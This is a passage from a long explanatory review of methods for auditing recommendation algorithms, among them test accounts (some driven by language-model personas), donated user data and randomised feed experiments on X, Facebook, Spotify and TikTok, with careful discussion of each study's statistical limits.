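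These results are good evidence that YouTube's recommendations did not, by themselves, draw typical viewers towards extreme videos in early 2023. They do not fully separate the effects of preference and recommendation, because earlier recommendations may have shaped the real users' histories. People also don't click at random. If 30% of the recommendations are partisan, a bot that picks randomly will watch partisan videos 30% of the time, but a person looking for them could choose one every time. Recommendations can therefore be more moderate on average than what a user watches and still include every video that user watches.

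The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, partly by watching each video for half as long as the real person had. Hosseinmardi and colleagues doubt that this changed YouTube's response much, but they cannot rule it out. They also cannot test what YouTube recommended before it changed its algorithm in 2019.

### Accounts that behave unlike people

Scripted accounts can be unrealistic in opposite ways. The accounts on X that never clicked gave the platform less data for personalisation than most people would, while the TikTok accounts that liked every fitness video gave it more. Replaying real users' histories helps, but those histories cannot show how the users would have reacted to a new recommendation.

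Some researchers now use language models to choose how test accounts react. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used a model to classify each video's topic and political stance, which determined how the account responded. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues wrote 14 personas based on American census and political survey data. They ran 80 accounts for each persona, 1,120 in total, on X from 5 to 28 November 2024. GPT-4o read each post and decided whether the persona would like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

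Each account used both the ranked For You feed and the chronological Following feed. The table shows how much more common each kind of post was in the ranked feed.

| Posts | All accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% (not significant) |
| Polarising | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Right-leaning | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | −6.1% (not significant) | −1.4% (not significant) | −17.0% |

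Toxic posts were rare in both feeds, so the 39.2% increase took them from 3.9% of posts to about 5.4%.

Ye and colleagues found that X gave left-leaning accounts more left-leaning voices, whereas Morosini and colleagues found no such increase. The results are compatible because Ye compared left-leaning accounts with balanced ones, while Morosini compared two feeds of the same account. Suppose left-leaning posts make up 10% of both of a left-leaning account's feeds but only 5% of a balanced account's ranked feed. Ye's comparison would show amplification, but Morosini's would not. Morosini's baseline also includes some of X's influence, because the model chose whom to follow from a page of accounts that X suggested.

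The larger aim was to separate the effects of what users do from the effects of what X knows about them. In an ordinary audit, an account posing as an older person might behave differently too, so researchers can't tell which difference X responded to. Morosini and colleagues kept each persona's instructions the same and changed only the age, gender or location that X could see or infer. These changes had no clear effect on average across the personas. But 26 of 252 estimates were statistically significant, about twice the 13 expected by chance, and a joint test also rejected the hypothesis that all the effects were zero. X may therefore respond to age or gender differently depending on how the user behaves, though the researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory.

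They argue that the model's behaviour only needs to be realistic enough to trigger personalisation and the same for every copy of a persona, so that any constant bias cancels out when they compare copies. This is a good defence of the claim that X responded to a change in a profile, but a less convincing defence of the size of the effect. If the response depends on behaviour, as their own results suggest, an unrealistic persona could show an effect that no real person experiences. The instructions also nudged the model to react to at least one post in five, which many people don't do.

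### Detection and special treatment

Platforms look for automated accounts because spammers and propagandists use them too. TikTok banned five of Mosnar's accounts towards the end of the audit and another 15 afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers could not run the audit. They suspected that the services they used to disguise the accounts' locations had led to the bans. Some of these services were not in the country they claimed to be in.

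An auditor can tell when a platform bans a test account. But a platform that recognises a test account could instead leave it running and show it a tamer feed, or stop using its likes to personalise recommendations. An auditor who saw only the feed might mistake this for the platform's normal behaviour.

Mosnar and colleagues checked whether TikTok treated their test accounts differently by using European privacy law to request its records of them. The watch histories were almost complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. Ordinary accounts used only through the website had the same gap, while actions in the mobile app appeared as expected. The check therefore gave no evidence that TikTok had singled out the test accounts, but it showed that an audit run through the website might underestimate the effect of a like.

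Companies can also respond to an audit by changing the behaviour it tested. Sandvig and colleagues describe how the researcher Benjamin Edelman found that Google placed its own health service first in searches for health terms, despite having said it would not do this. Google stopped after the finding received publicity, but a company could instead fix a few well-known test searches and leave similar ones unchanged. Auditors can make this harder by keeping their profiles and search terms secret until they finish, and by varying them in later tests. They can also compare test accounts with feeds collected from real users, which a platform would find harder to alter for an audit without affecting its customers.

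*Platform-supported Auditing of Social Media Algorithms for Public Interest* (2023) argues that outside methods have significant limitations and do not generalise well, and proposes audits with the platform's support. That would avoid bans, but the company would know when someone was testing it.

### Results that go out of date

Mosnar and colleagues spent nine person-months trying to repeat earlier audits of TikTok. One earlier team's published code lacked essential parts, and another team's link no longer worked. TikTok had added livestreams and many more adverts, and it changed the structure of its web pages several times during the new audit.

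The earlier audits had found that following a creator affected recommendations most, but in January and February 2025, watching a video for longer had the strongest effect. TikTok may have changed its algorithm, but the missing likes and follows could also explain the difference. So could a flaw in an earlier design, in which accounts watched some videos of interest for less time than irrelevant ones.

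The choice of metric affected how similar feeds from different countries appeared. When Mosnar and colleagues measured the share of hashtags that videos had in common, feeds in most other countries were about a tenth as similar to the American feeds as the American feeds were to each other. When they counted any two videos that shared a hashtag as similar, the figures were about 65% between countries and 80–90% among the American accounts.

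They recommend publishing the code and data, and repeating the same audit over time. Language models could make this easier, because a persona run by a model can react to whatever is in the feed, while a script that looks for hashtags about one sports event becomes useless once people stop posting about it. But the model has to stay the same between audits. If researchers replace GPT-4o with a newer model, they won't know whether a change in the feed came from the platform or from their own test accounts.

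## Records and reports from real users

Test accounts can show what a platform recommends, but they have no tastes of their own and never cancel a subscription. To find out how people use recommendations over months or years, researchers need evidence from the people themselves. It comes from three main sources:

- Platform logs are a company's own records of what people saw, clicked or played. They can cover every user for years and include outcomes such as cancellations. Outsiders seldom get them unless the company agrees or a law requires it.
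- In data donation, users voluntarily give researchers their own records. They may download a file from the platform, or install a browser extension that captures their feed. Researchers can also ask donors about their politics or race, which the platform may not know.
- Users' own reports, in surveys, interviews or public complaints, can reveal what people noticed and how they felt about it. But a user rarely knows what the platform showed anyone else.

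These sources may show that people who rely more on an algorithm behave differently, but that alone does not establish that the algorithm is the cause. Suppose a student plays varied albums at weekends and a recommended playlist of quiet piano music while she works, so her recommended listening is narrower than the rest. Her log doesn't show whether, without recommendations, she would have put together the same piano playlist herself or worked to more varied music.

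### Listening diversity on Spotify

Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, used the company's logs of more than 100 million users, who played songs about 70 billion times in four weeks of July 2019. To measure how varied each person's listening was, they first needed a measure of how similar songs are. A model trained on 850 million playlists turned every song into a list of 40 numbers, so that songs that often appear on the same playlists have similar lists. The researchers averaged the lists for everything a user had played and compared each song with that average:

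score = Σ (plays of song × similarity of song to the user's average) / total plays

The similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose each song had only two numbers, with song A at (1, 0) and song B at (0, 1). Someone who plays only A scores 1. Someone who plays each song once has an average of (0.5, 0.5) and scores 0.71. Someone who plays A nine times and B once scores 0.91. A high score therefore means narrow listening. Measures that only count plays would rate a funk song and a Gregorian chant as no more varied than two Beatles songs.

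Anderson and colleagues calculated separate diversity scores for music that users chose, by searching or playing their own collections, and for music that Spotify chose. For the vast majority of subscribers, the music Spotify chose was less varied than the music they chose themselves. But Spotify's choices included playlists compiled by its editors, so the difference is not purely an effect of algorithms. When users played a saved song from their collections, it counted as their choice even if they had discovered it through a recommendation.

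People who listened to more varied music were more likely to stay. Among the least active subscribers, the share who left within a year was 30 percentage points above the average for all subscribers for those with the narrowest listening, and 5 points above it for those with the most varied. Among the most active users of the free version, those with the most varied listening were 35 points more likely to become subscribers than those with the narrowest. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that varied listening may not cause people to stay, since both could be signs of a keen music lover.

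The scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.56 between July 2018 and July 2019. In July 2019, users whose listening had become more varied over the year played relatively more from their own playlists and less from radio, charts and editors' playlists than users whose listening had narrowed. The researchers interpret this as a shift away from recommendations. However, the comparison covers only that month, and the first group may already have relied less on recommendations a year earlier. Even a real shift could have resulted from a growing interest in varied music.

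The study also included a randomised test on 540,000 users of the free version. Ordering songs by similarity to a user's taste, instead of by popularity, increased plays by 26% among narrow listeners and 10% among broad ones. The test did not measure whether this ordering made anyone's listening narrower.

The effect may also depend on whether an algorithm or an editor makes the recommendation. *Follow the guides* (2021) sorted streaming users into four categories by how they discovered music, and found that algorithmic and editorial recommendations could push diversity in opposite directions, depending on the type of user. An average over all users could hide both effects.

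### Women in music recommendations

In *Break the Loop*, Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) interviewed nine musicians, seven of them men. The musicians generally opposed steering listeners towards particular genres, but all agreed that platforms should promote women's music. The researchers then tested matrix factorisation on public listening records from Last.fm, a site where people log and share the music they listen to.

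In the larger dataset, women made up about the same share of the recommended artists (25.4%) as of the artists in users' past listening (25.3%). But on average, 6.8 artists came before the first woman in a user's list of recommendations, compared with 0.6 before the first man.

Part of this gap arises because there are fewer women artists. With random recommendations, an average of 3.3 artists came before the first woman and 0.3 before the first man. The recommender placing women lower could explain the rest, but differences in users' taste could also contribute. Suppose half the users get lists with 40% women and the other half get lists with 10%, all in random order. An average of 1.5 men come before the first woman in the first group's lists and 9 in the second's, for an overall average of 5.25. If every list had 25% women, the average would be only 3. The first woman can therefore appear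 late on average even if no list ranks women below equally suitable men.

Ferraro and colleagues also simulated a feedback loop of 20 rounds. In each round, users listened to all ten recommended artists and the recommender was retrained on the result. Moving every man down seven places raised women's share of recommendations to almost 2 percentage points above their share of past listening, and reduced a standard measure of accuracy by 4.9% on average. Moving men down 20 places raised the share by more than 6 points but reduced accuracy by 15%. As the simulation went on, the recommender began to suggest more women on its own, and fewer artists needed to be moved.

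Real listeners would skip some of the recommendations, which could weaken this effect. *It's Not You, It's Me*, a follow-up simulation by Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer, varied how simulated users chose and found that the re-ranking strategy affected gender fairness over time more than the choice model did. The result therefore depends less on one assumption about behaviour, though it still comes from a simulation.

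The artists' genders came from MusicBrainz, an open music encyclopedia. The study covered only solo artists listed as male or female, so it could not show how the recommender treated bands or non-binary musicians. Utrecht University's *Music recommendation algorithms are unfair to female artists* calls the lack of data beyond these two categories "a massive obstacle".

Popularity bias may also depend on listeners' gender. In *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems*, Lesota, Melchiorre and colleagues (2021) found that most of the recommenders they tested on Last.fm data intensified this bias for female users.

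### Local music

*Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?* (Matrosova, Louail and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of records to examine whether recommenders favour global hits over local music. It calculates the bias for each user by subtracting the local share of their listening from the local share of their recommendations. If French music makes up 40% of a French user's plays but only 30% of their recommendations, the bias is −10 percentage points.

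An earlier study of Last.fm users found that a neural recommender favoured foreign music, while a simpler method favoured local music in most countries. Matrosova and colleagues got similar results with the same data. They then repeated the test on 30,000 users of the streaming service Deezer in France, Germany and Brazil. When suggesting ten songs, both recommenders favoured local music in all three countries.

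Last.fm and Deezer had very different audiences. Only one of the ten most-played songs among French Last.fm users was by a French act, compared with seven on Deezer. Last.fm attracts enthusiasts who like to catalogue their music, and the French sample had just 254 people.

The results also depended on what counted as local. Deezer records both the country where an artist is active and the country the artist comes from, and MusicBrainz has its own labels. The table shows the local share of Deezer plays, excluding songs with no country label.

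| Listeners | By country of activity | By country of origin | By MusicBrainz label | Plays with a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 50% | 34% | 38% | 75–76% |
| Germany | 40% | 30% | 33% | 60–69% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 38% | 36–41% |

In Germany, the neural recommender seemed to favour foreign music when the researchers defined local music by country of activity, and local music when they defined it by country of origin. Missing labels create even more uncertainty. By country of activity, 19% of all Brazilian plays were definitely local, but another 59% had no label, so the true share could be from 19% to 78%. With gaps this large, better labels would probably be more useful than testing more recommenders.

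Creatives Unite's *Available but invisible* (2026) reports that only 14% of songs in EU streaming charts are by artists from another EU country. The figure comes from the European Commission's *Study on the Discoverability of Diverse European Cultural Content* (2026). Charts reflect language, marketing and taste as well as recommendations, so the figure does not show why the share is low.

The number of local artists among the 10,000 most streamed in Australia fell by 30% between 2021 and 2024, according to a report by Spotify's former chief economist, Will Page, who blamed algorithms. *Is Spotify's AI 'killing' Australian music?* (Malik and Morrow, 2026) examined 5,000 Spotify playlists from seven English-speaking countries. It found that AI-generated Australian playlists relied heavily on global listening patterns and were less likely than editors' playlists to include diverse music. This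 makes Page's explanation more plausible, but the study covered what Spotify offered rather than what Australians played, so it cannot show how much of the fall recommendations caused.

### Two feeds for the same person

Comparing heavy and light users of an algorithm confuses its effects with differences between the users. Researchers can avoid this by collecting a ranked feed and a chronological feed from the same person at the same time. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* used such pairs of Twitter feeds from 806 Americans, recruited through an online panel in February 2023, shortly before the platform became X. Milli and others had collected the feeds for their earlier audit of divisive content.

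About 77% of the participants leaned left. The researchers therefore matched each of the 188 right-leaning participants with a left-leaning one of similar race, gender, education, age, income and reason for using Twitter. They measured an account's visibility by counting how many of these 376 people had at least one of its posts in their feed. Elon Musk's account appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 ranked ones, while the Associated Press appeared in 52 chronological feeds and 12 ranked ones.

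The ranked feeds were less politically segregated but more unequal than the chronological feeds, a combination that is possible in theory. Participants on the same political side had less in common, relative to those on opposite sides, when feeds were ranked. An index of how far the most visible account exceeded the others rose from 0.24 in the chronological feeds to 0.46 in the ranked feeds, largely because of Musk.

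Right-leaning accounts gained visibility among Democrats, Republicans and independents. They appeared in Democrats' ranked feeds about twice as often as expected from the accounts those users followed. To explain which accounts gained visibility, the researchers analysed 2,667 accounts that at least three participants followed. They used a language model to label posts that stirred up conflict, and checked whether Musk had replied to or reposted each account since buying Twitter.

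Accounts that Musk had interacted with gained an average of 1.5 more participants out of 376 than otherwise similar accounts. Accounts with more conflict-stirring posts also gained visibility, while accounts with more political posts, more external links, or official verification as a business or government lost it. Musk had interacted with 99 right-leaning accounts, about twice as many as expected if he had ignored politics. On average, 30% of posts from right-leaning accounts stirred conflict, compared with 22% from left-leaning accounts.

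After controlling for attention from Musk and differences in posting, the analysis found no remaining advantage for right-leaning accounts over neutral ones, but left-leaning accounts still had a disadvantage. The analysis explained about 26% of the variation in visibility changes.

The direction of causation is also uncertain, because Musk may have replied to some accounts because the algorithm was already showing them to him. The labels for conflict were imperfect, and the researchers checked them against only 200 posts, all labelled by one member of their team.

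Comparing two feeds for the same person removes differences between people, but the ranked feed still reflects that person's past behaviour. The comparison also covers a single moment, so it cannot show whom people would follow or what they would post after months with only a chronological feed.

### The Netflix artwork dispute

Users may notice effects that logs and captured feeds miss because nobody thought to record them. In October 2018, the writer Stacia L. Brown asked other Black Netflix users whether the service showed them posters with Black cast members to persuade them to watch. Netflix had advertised the comedy *Like Father* to her with a picture of two Black actors in minor roles, although its stars, Kristen Bell and Kelsey Grammer, are white. Other viewers shared similar examples.

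Netflix, which does not ask members for their race, replied that it personalised artwork using only their viewing history.

The screenshots proved that some posters gave a misleading impression of who was in a film, but they could not show that Black viewers saw such posters more often. Suppose a film has five posters and Netflix assigns them at random. A fifth of Black viewers would see the one with the minor Black characters, and some would find it odd enough to post a screenshot. A fifth of white viewers would see it too but would have less reason to mention it. The complaints could therefore look the same whether or not Netflix personalised the posters.

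Netflix's answer did not rule out a racial pattern either, since viewing history can correlate with race. Suppose the system shows that poster to everyone who has watched several films with Black leads, and that 60% of Black members and 15% of white members have. Black members would then be four times as likely to see the poster.

Researchers would have needed to know which posters a large group of people saw, along with each person's race and viewing history, to settle the question. Netflix said it lacked the data on race, but volunteers could have supplied all three. Comparing Black and white volunteers overall would test the viewers' complaint, and comparing those with similar viewing histories would help test the company's explanation.

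Surveys can also leave a dispute unresolved when each side cites a different figure. *8%* (Hilbert, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) describes how the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed Meta's internal research under the headline that one in five teenagers said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. Meta replied that the headline could equally have described positive or neutral effects, and 37% had in fact said it made them feel better. Reporting both figures is fairer than reporting only one, but neither shows how the teenagers would have felt without Instagram.

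### Participatory auditing

In participatory auditing, people affected by a system examine it together and help decide what counts as a fault. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) reports on three such workshops, held with 21 people at the University of Glasgow. Participants searched a copy of Wikipedia using two ranking methods, one that matched keywords and one that used a neural network to judge meaning. They also tried different levels of explanation and control, and examined a ranking that the researchers had secretly manipulated.

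The methods' scores differed greatly on some searches. For "famous doctor", the keyword method scored 0.09 on a measure of how well it placed relevant pages near the top, while the neural method scored 1, the maximum. Unlike the Netflix viewers, participants could compare the two sets of results directly.

They identified possible harms to people's knowledge, to how groups are represented and to society more widely. They also asked to see which documents the system could search and how it ranked them, and wanted a way to challenge the results. A standard relevance score would not have revealed these concerns.

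However, participants did not detect the manipulation. They had come to trust the neural method because its results seemed good, and they examined it less critically. This is a serious limitation, since people may be least likely to notice faults in systems that usually work well. Rezk and colleagues therefore propose using participatory audits alongside expert ones. Most of their participants were students or researchers, and all had expressed an interest in the topic, so the workshops can help researchers decide what to measure but not estimate how common any problem is.

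### Volunteers, privacy and missing groups

Self-selection affects donated data too. Researchers can correct for some differences between volunteers and other users, as the Twitter study did by matching participants. But matching on age and income doesn't help if volunteers are also more trusting or more interested in politics and researchers haven't measured those traits.

Asking for less information might attract more volunteers, but it would make groups harder to compare. The Last.fm dataset behind *Unveiling the Listener Structure Underlying K-pop's Global Success* (2025) has records from 120,332 people, but 65,136 of them gave no country. The study's final sample had 55,177 users, almost all with a known country. If people who withhold their country have different tastes, even two billion listening records cannot correct the resulting bias.

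Removing names doesn't fully protect donors. In 2008, Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that someone who knew a few of a subscriber's film ratings and their approximate dates could often find that subscriber's record in the anonymised Netflix Prize data. Adding race or politics to such records makes them more useful for studying divided audiences, but more harmful if they leak. Captured social media feeds also contain posts by friends who never agreed to take part.

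## Randomised experiments on live platforms

Researchers can assign real users to different feeds at random to find out how people change after months of using only one feed. Comparing two feeds captured from the same person shows only how the feeds differ. If enough people take part in the experiment, the groups start out similar even in traits that nobody measured, such as curiosity or trust, so a later difference between them probably comes from the feed. The volunteers may still not be typical of other users.

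Researchers can assign a feed, but they usually can't make people use it. Those who go back to their old feed may differ from those who stick with the new one, so leaving them out would make the groups unequal again. The usual solution is to compare people by their assigned feed, whether or not they used it. This gives the intention-to-treat effect:

intention-to-treat effect = average outcome in the group assigned the new feed − average outcome in the group assigned the old feed

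Suppose a ranked feed raises the share of people who hold some opinion from 20% to 30%, but 15% of the people assigned to each feed use the other one. The share is then 0.85 × 30% + 0.15 × 20% = 28.5% among those assigned to the ranked feed and 21.5% among those assigned to the chronological feed, so the intention-to-treat effect is 7 percentage points. Dividing this by the difference in actual use gives the effect on people who followed the instructions, 7 / (0.85 − 0.15) = 10 points.

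### The Meta election experiment

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run with Meta on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. From 24 September to 23 December, a random group of consenting users got a chronological feed, while the others kept the usual ranked one. More than 20,000 users of each platform took part.

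People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They spent some of the time saved on competitors such as TikTok and YouTube, according to Fortune (2023). On both platforms, they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, and less uncivil content.

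None of this significantly affected the main political attitudes. The researchers measured political knowledge, polarisation on issues and affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The experiment was large enough to detect a change in affective polarisation of about 0.03 standard deviations. Boxell and colleagues estimated that affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, so 0.03 is roughly the average yearly rise.

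This is good evidence against a large, rapid effect, but weaker evidence against a slow one. On average, participants answered the survey questions about six weeks into the experiment. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations every six weeks would add up to about 0.26 in a year. Nothing in the experiment suggests that this happens, and there are other reasons to doubt that social media caused most of the rise in polarisation. Polarisation had been growing for decades before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet.

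Other experiments from the same project made more specific changes to what people saw, with similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) cut 23,377 users' exposure to politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes. An experiment published in July 2026 removed posts by untrustworthy sources from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 users for three months. Exposure to these sources fell by about 70%, but none of the ten outcomes on each platform changed, including belief in false claims.

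Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, points out in the university's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that this was a small change. It removed about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user viewed each day. A source counted as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checkers had caught it at least twice, so misleading posts from other sources stayed in the feed.

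### Emergency changes during the experiment

The control group in an experiment should keep the ordinary product, but in November 2020 Meta changed the ranked feed for everyone. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, 2024) drew attention to 63 emergency measures that Meta introduced to limit misinformation around the election and that Guess and colleagues had not reported.

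The emergency measures affect how to interpret the finding about untrustworthy content. Guess and colleagues found that its share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If a sample of chronological posts contained 100 untrustworthy ones, a ranked sample of the same size would contain about 59. Using a separate dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election. If the emergency measures caused this fall, the ranked sample would have contained about 78 untrustworthy posts without them, and ordinary ranking would reduce untrustworthy content by 22%, about half the published figure.

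That calculation probably corrects too much, because the experiment had already run for nearly six weeks before the election. The two studies also defined untrustworthy sources differently, and the public does not know when Meta introduced most of the measures. The direction of the result may well be right, but the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to Facebook's ordinary feed.

The null effects on attitudes still hold for the comparison between a chronological feed and the feed Meta ran that autumn, but might not hold for a ranked feed without emergency measures. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might give different results, but readers could not have known that the system had changed partway through the experiment.

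The dispute was partly about Meta's role. According to University College Dublin, the company funded the study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, but said it had no right to approve the paper before publication. Courthouse News reported that *Science* published the criticism alongside an editorial and a letter from the original researchers. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as its independent observer, called the arrangement with Meta "independence by permission" and, according to UTS, warned against making it the model for future research.

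Bagchi and colleagues add that although researchers register their plans before an experiment, platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. A company that knew it was being studied could therefore improve its algorithm temporarily, though they don't accuse Meta of doing this. Their own analysis relied on data from Meta that the company had not updated since 2022.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

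X lets people choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so researchers can run an experiment by paying users to choose a particular setting. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues did this in the summer of 2023, without the company's help, for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov and offered each $2.50 to keep to a randomly assigned feed and complete a second survey about seven weeks later. In total, 4,965 people completed both surveys.

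Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, which is X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. Random assignment made about half of each group switch. The experiment could therefore measure the effect of turning the algorithm on separately from the effect of turning it off, whereas the Meta experiment only turned it off.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
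|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considers the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Uses X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

The first row shows the average share of Republican priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime, that participants adopted. Turning the algorithm on raised it by 4.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of plausible values) of 0.7 to 8.7. It also raised the share of people who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable by 5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2). Sentiment against the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, rose by 7.4 points.

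To guard against chance findings among so many questions, Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Turning the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Turning it off had no significant effect on the index or on any attitude in the table.

Party identification and affective polarisation did not change significantly, but people's views on current issues shifted. The shift seemed to occur mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

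### How solid the asymmetry is

A significant effect in one group and an insignificant one in another do not prove that the effects differ. Only 1,206 participants started on the chronological feed, compared with 3,759 on the ranked one. The 5.5-point change in views of the Trump investigations corresponds to about 32 of the 580 people who turned the algorithm on. The estimates for turning the algorithm off are more precise because they come from a larger group, and they rule out a reversal of the same size on the combined index.

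If turning the algorithm off exactly reversed the effect of turning it on, the two effects would add up to zero. Gauthier and colleagues include a formal test of this in their methods, and we can do a rough version using their main results. On the combined index, the effects add up to 0.124 + 0.017 = 0.141 standard deviations. If we treat the two groups as independent, the 95% interval is about 0.05 to 0.24, so turning the algorithm off does not seem to exactly reverse the effect of turning it on. On the question about the Trump investigations, the effects add up to 5.5 − 1.0 = 4.5 points, with an interval of about −1 to 10. The evidence for an asymmetry is therefore good for political attitudes as a whole but weaker for this question.

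Even a real difference might come from the participants rather than the algorithm. Researchers chose at random who would switch feeds, but participants had chosen their original feeds themselves. Those who started on the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white and better educated, and used X more for hard news. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such traits. They acknowledge that unmeasured traits could still explain it, for example if people who want more control over their feed also react differently to what they see.

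Compliance is less of a concern. In the second survey, 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among volunteers who installed a browser extension, 89% were recorded on their assigned setting. If the 85% figure was accurate and the same in every group, and everyone else used the opposite feed throughout, the effect on people who complied would be about 1.4 times the intention-to-treat effect. The change in views of the Trump investigations would then be nearly 8 points. Gauthier and colleagues made a similar correction and found the same overall pattern.

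Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 1,078 (17.8%) did not complete the second. The paper gives a dropout rate of 21.8%, which may include people who left during the first survey, after their assignment. That rate was almost identical for the two assigned feeds, but slightly higher among people who had to switch feeds (22.7%) than among those who did not (20.9%).

If conservatives were more likely to stay in one group than the other, the resulting difference could look like an effect of the feed. Gauthier and colleagues checked for this with Lee bounds, which estimate how far selective dropout could have moved the result. The method removes the surplus participants from the group that kept more people, once by dropping those with the highest scores and once by dropping those with the lowest. They concluded that selective dropout did not meaningfully affect their findings.

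### Following accounts that the algorithm introduced

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the effect of the algorithm persists because people keep following accounts they found through it. To investigate this, they used the browser extension to capture the first 100 posts in each volunteer's chronological feed and the first 100 in their ranked feed. News organisations wrote 26.7% of posts in the chronological feeds but only 11.3% in the ranked ones, while political activists wrote 21.5% and 27.3% respectively. The share of conservative posts was 14.6% in the chronological feeds and 17.1% in the ranked ones, a larger difference than for liberal posts, which made up 32.0% and 33.0%. Huszár and colleagues had found a similar tilt to the right in Twitter's 2020 holdout study.

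People who turned the algorithm on followed more conservative accounts (an increase of 0.17 standard deviations), especially those of political activists (0.18). How much they followed liberal accounts or news outlets did not change significantly. Among the volunteers with the extension, those who had turned the algorithm on had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who had not. Someone who then went back to the chronological feed would keep seeing these posts.

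By contrast, turning the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts people followed. This fits the explanation, because people who had already found activists through the ranked feed would keep seeing them.

However, the experiment randomised feeds rather than the accounts people followed. It shows that the algorithm changed both people's attitudes and the accounts they followed, but not that following different accounts changed their attitudes. The data on followed accounts also cover only 556 of the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed. Researchers could test for this causal link by turning the algorithm off for a group of users and, for a random half of them, also hiding accounts they had discovered through the ranked feed. If attitudes shifted back only in that half, the evidence for the link would be much stronger.

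Another difficulty is that many people on the chronological feed had probably used the ranked one before, since it was the default. If its effects lasted indefinitely, turning it on again should have changed little. Perhaps the effects fade slowly, or perhaps these people had last used the ranked feed before Elon Musk bought the company, when the feed promoted different accounts.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

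Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. On Facebook, for example, it reduced uncivil content but increased political content. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) instead changed the position of one kind of post, using a browser extension that intercepted X's ranked feed and reordered it before the user saw it.

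*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes the method. A language model scored each political post on eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of the eight features counted as hostile, and they made up an average of 10.6% of participants' feeds before the intervention.

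The team ran two experiments in parallel in the summer of 2024. In one, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, it inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds. Control groups used the same extension but saw their feeds in the original order. Feeds stayed unchanged for the first three days, then the treatment ran for seven. Exposure to hostile posts fell by 91% in the first experiment and rose by 23% in the second. One of the researchers told Northeastern University that the team didn't remove any posts.

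The day after the treatment ended, 1,256 people rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Ratings were 2.1 degrees warmer in the group with fewer hostile posts than in its control group, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 4.1. In the group with more hostile posts, they were 2.5 degrees colder, with an interval of 0.2 to 4.8. Piccardi and colleagues compare these differences to about three years of long-term growth in polarisation.

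Participants also answered short surveys inside the feed. Reducing hostile posts lowered their anger by 5 points on a 100-point scale and their sadness by about 4, while increasing such posts raised both. These effects had disappeared by the final survey. The change in feelings towards the other party might fade too, but nobody measured it again later.

The results come from people who used X on a computer and whose feeds contained at least 5% political content. The researchers also excluded participants who barely used X during the ten days. This departs from a strict intention-to-treat comparison, because the treatment could have affected who used X. However, the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between the treatment and control groups.

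Piccardi and colleagues argue that a platform could probably reduce hostile posts with little effect on engagement, since none of their engagement measures changed significantly. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on attitudes. People shown fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group, a relative difference of 38%. The experiment was too small to tell whether this difference was due to chance, but a fall of that size might matter to a company.

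The experiment also showed that outsiders can test a ranking rule a platform has not adopted. Jenny Allen and Joshua Tucker note in CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) that real-world experiments on platform features generally need the company's collaboration, which is rare. Browser extensions don't need this collaboration, but they can reorder only the posts the platform sends to the browser, and Piccardi's version didn't work in the mobile app.

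### What people click and what they say they want

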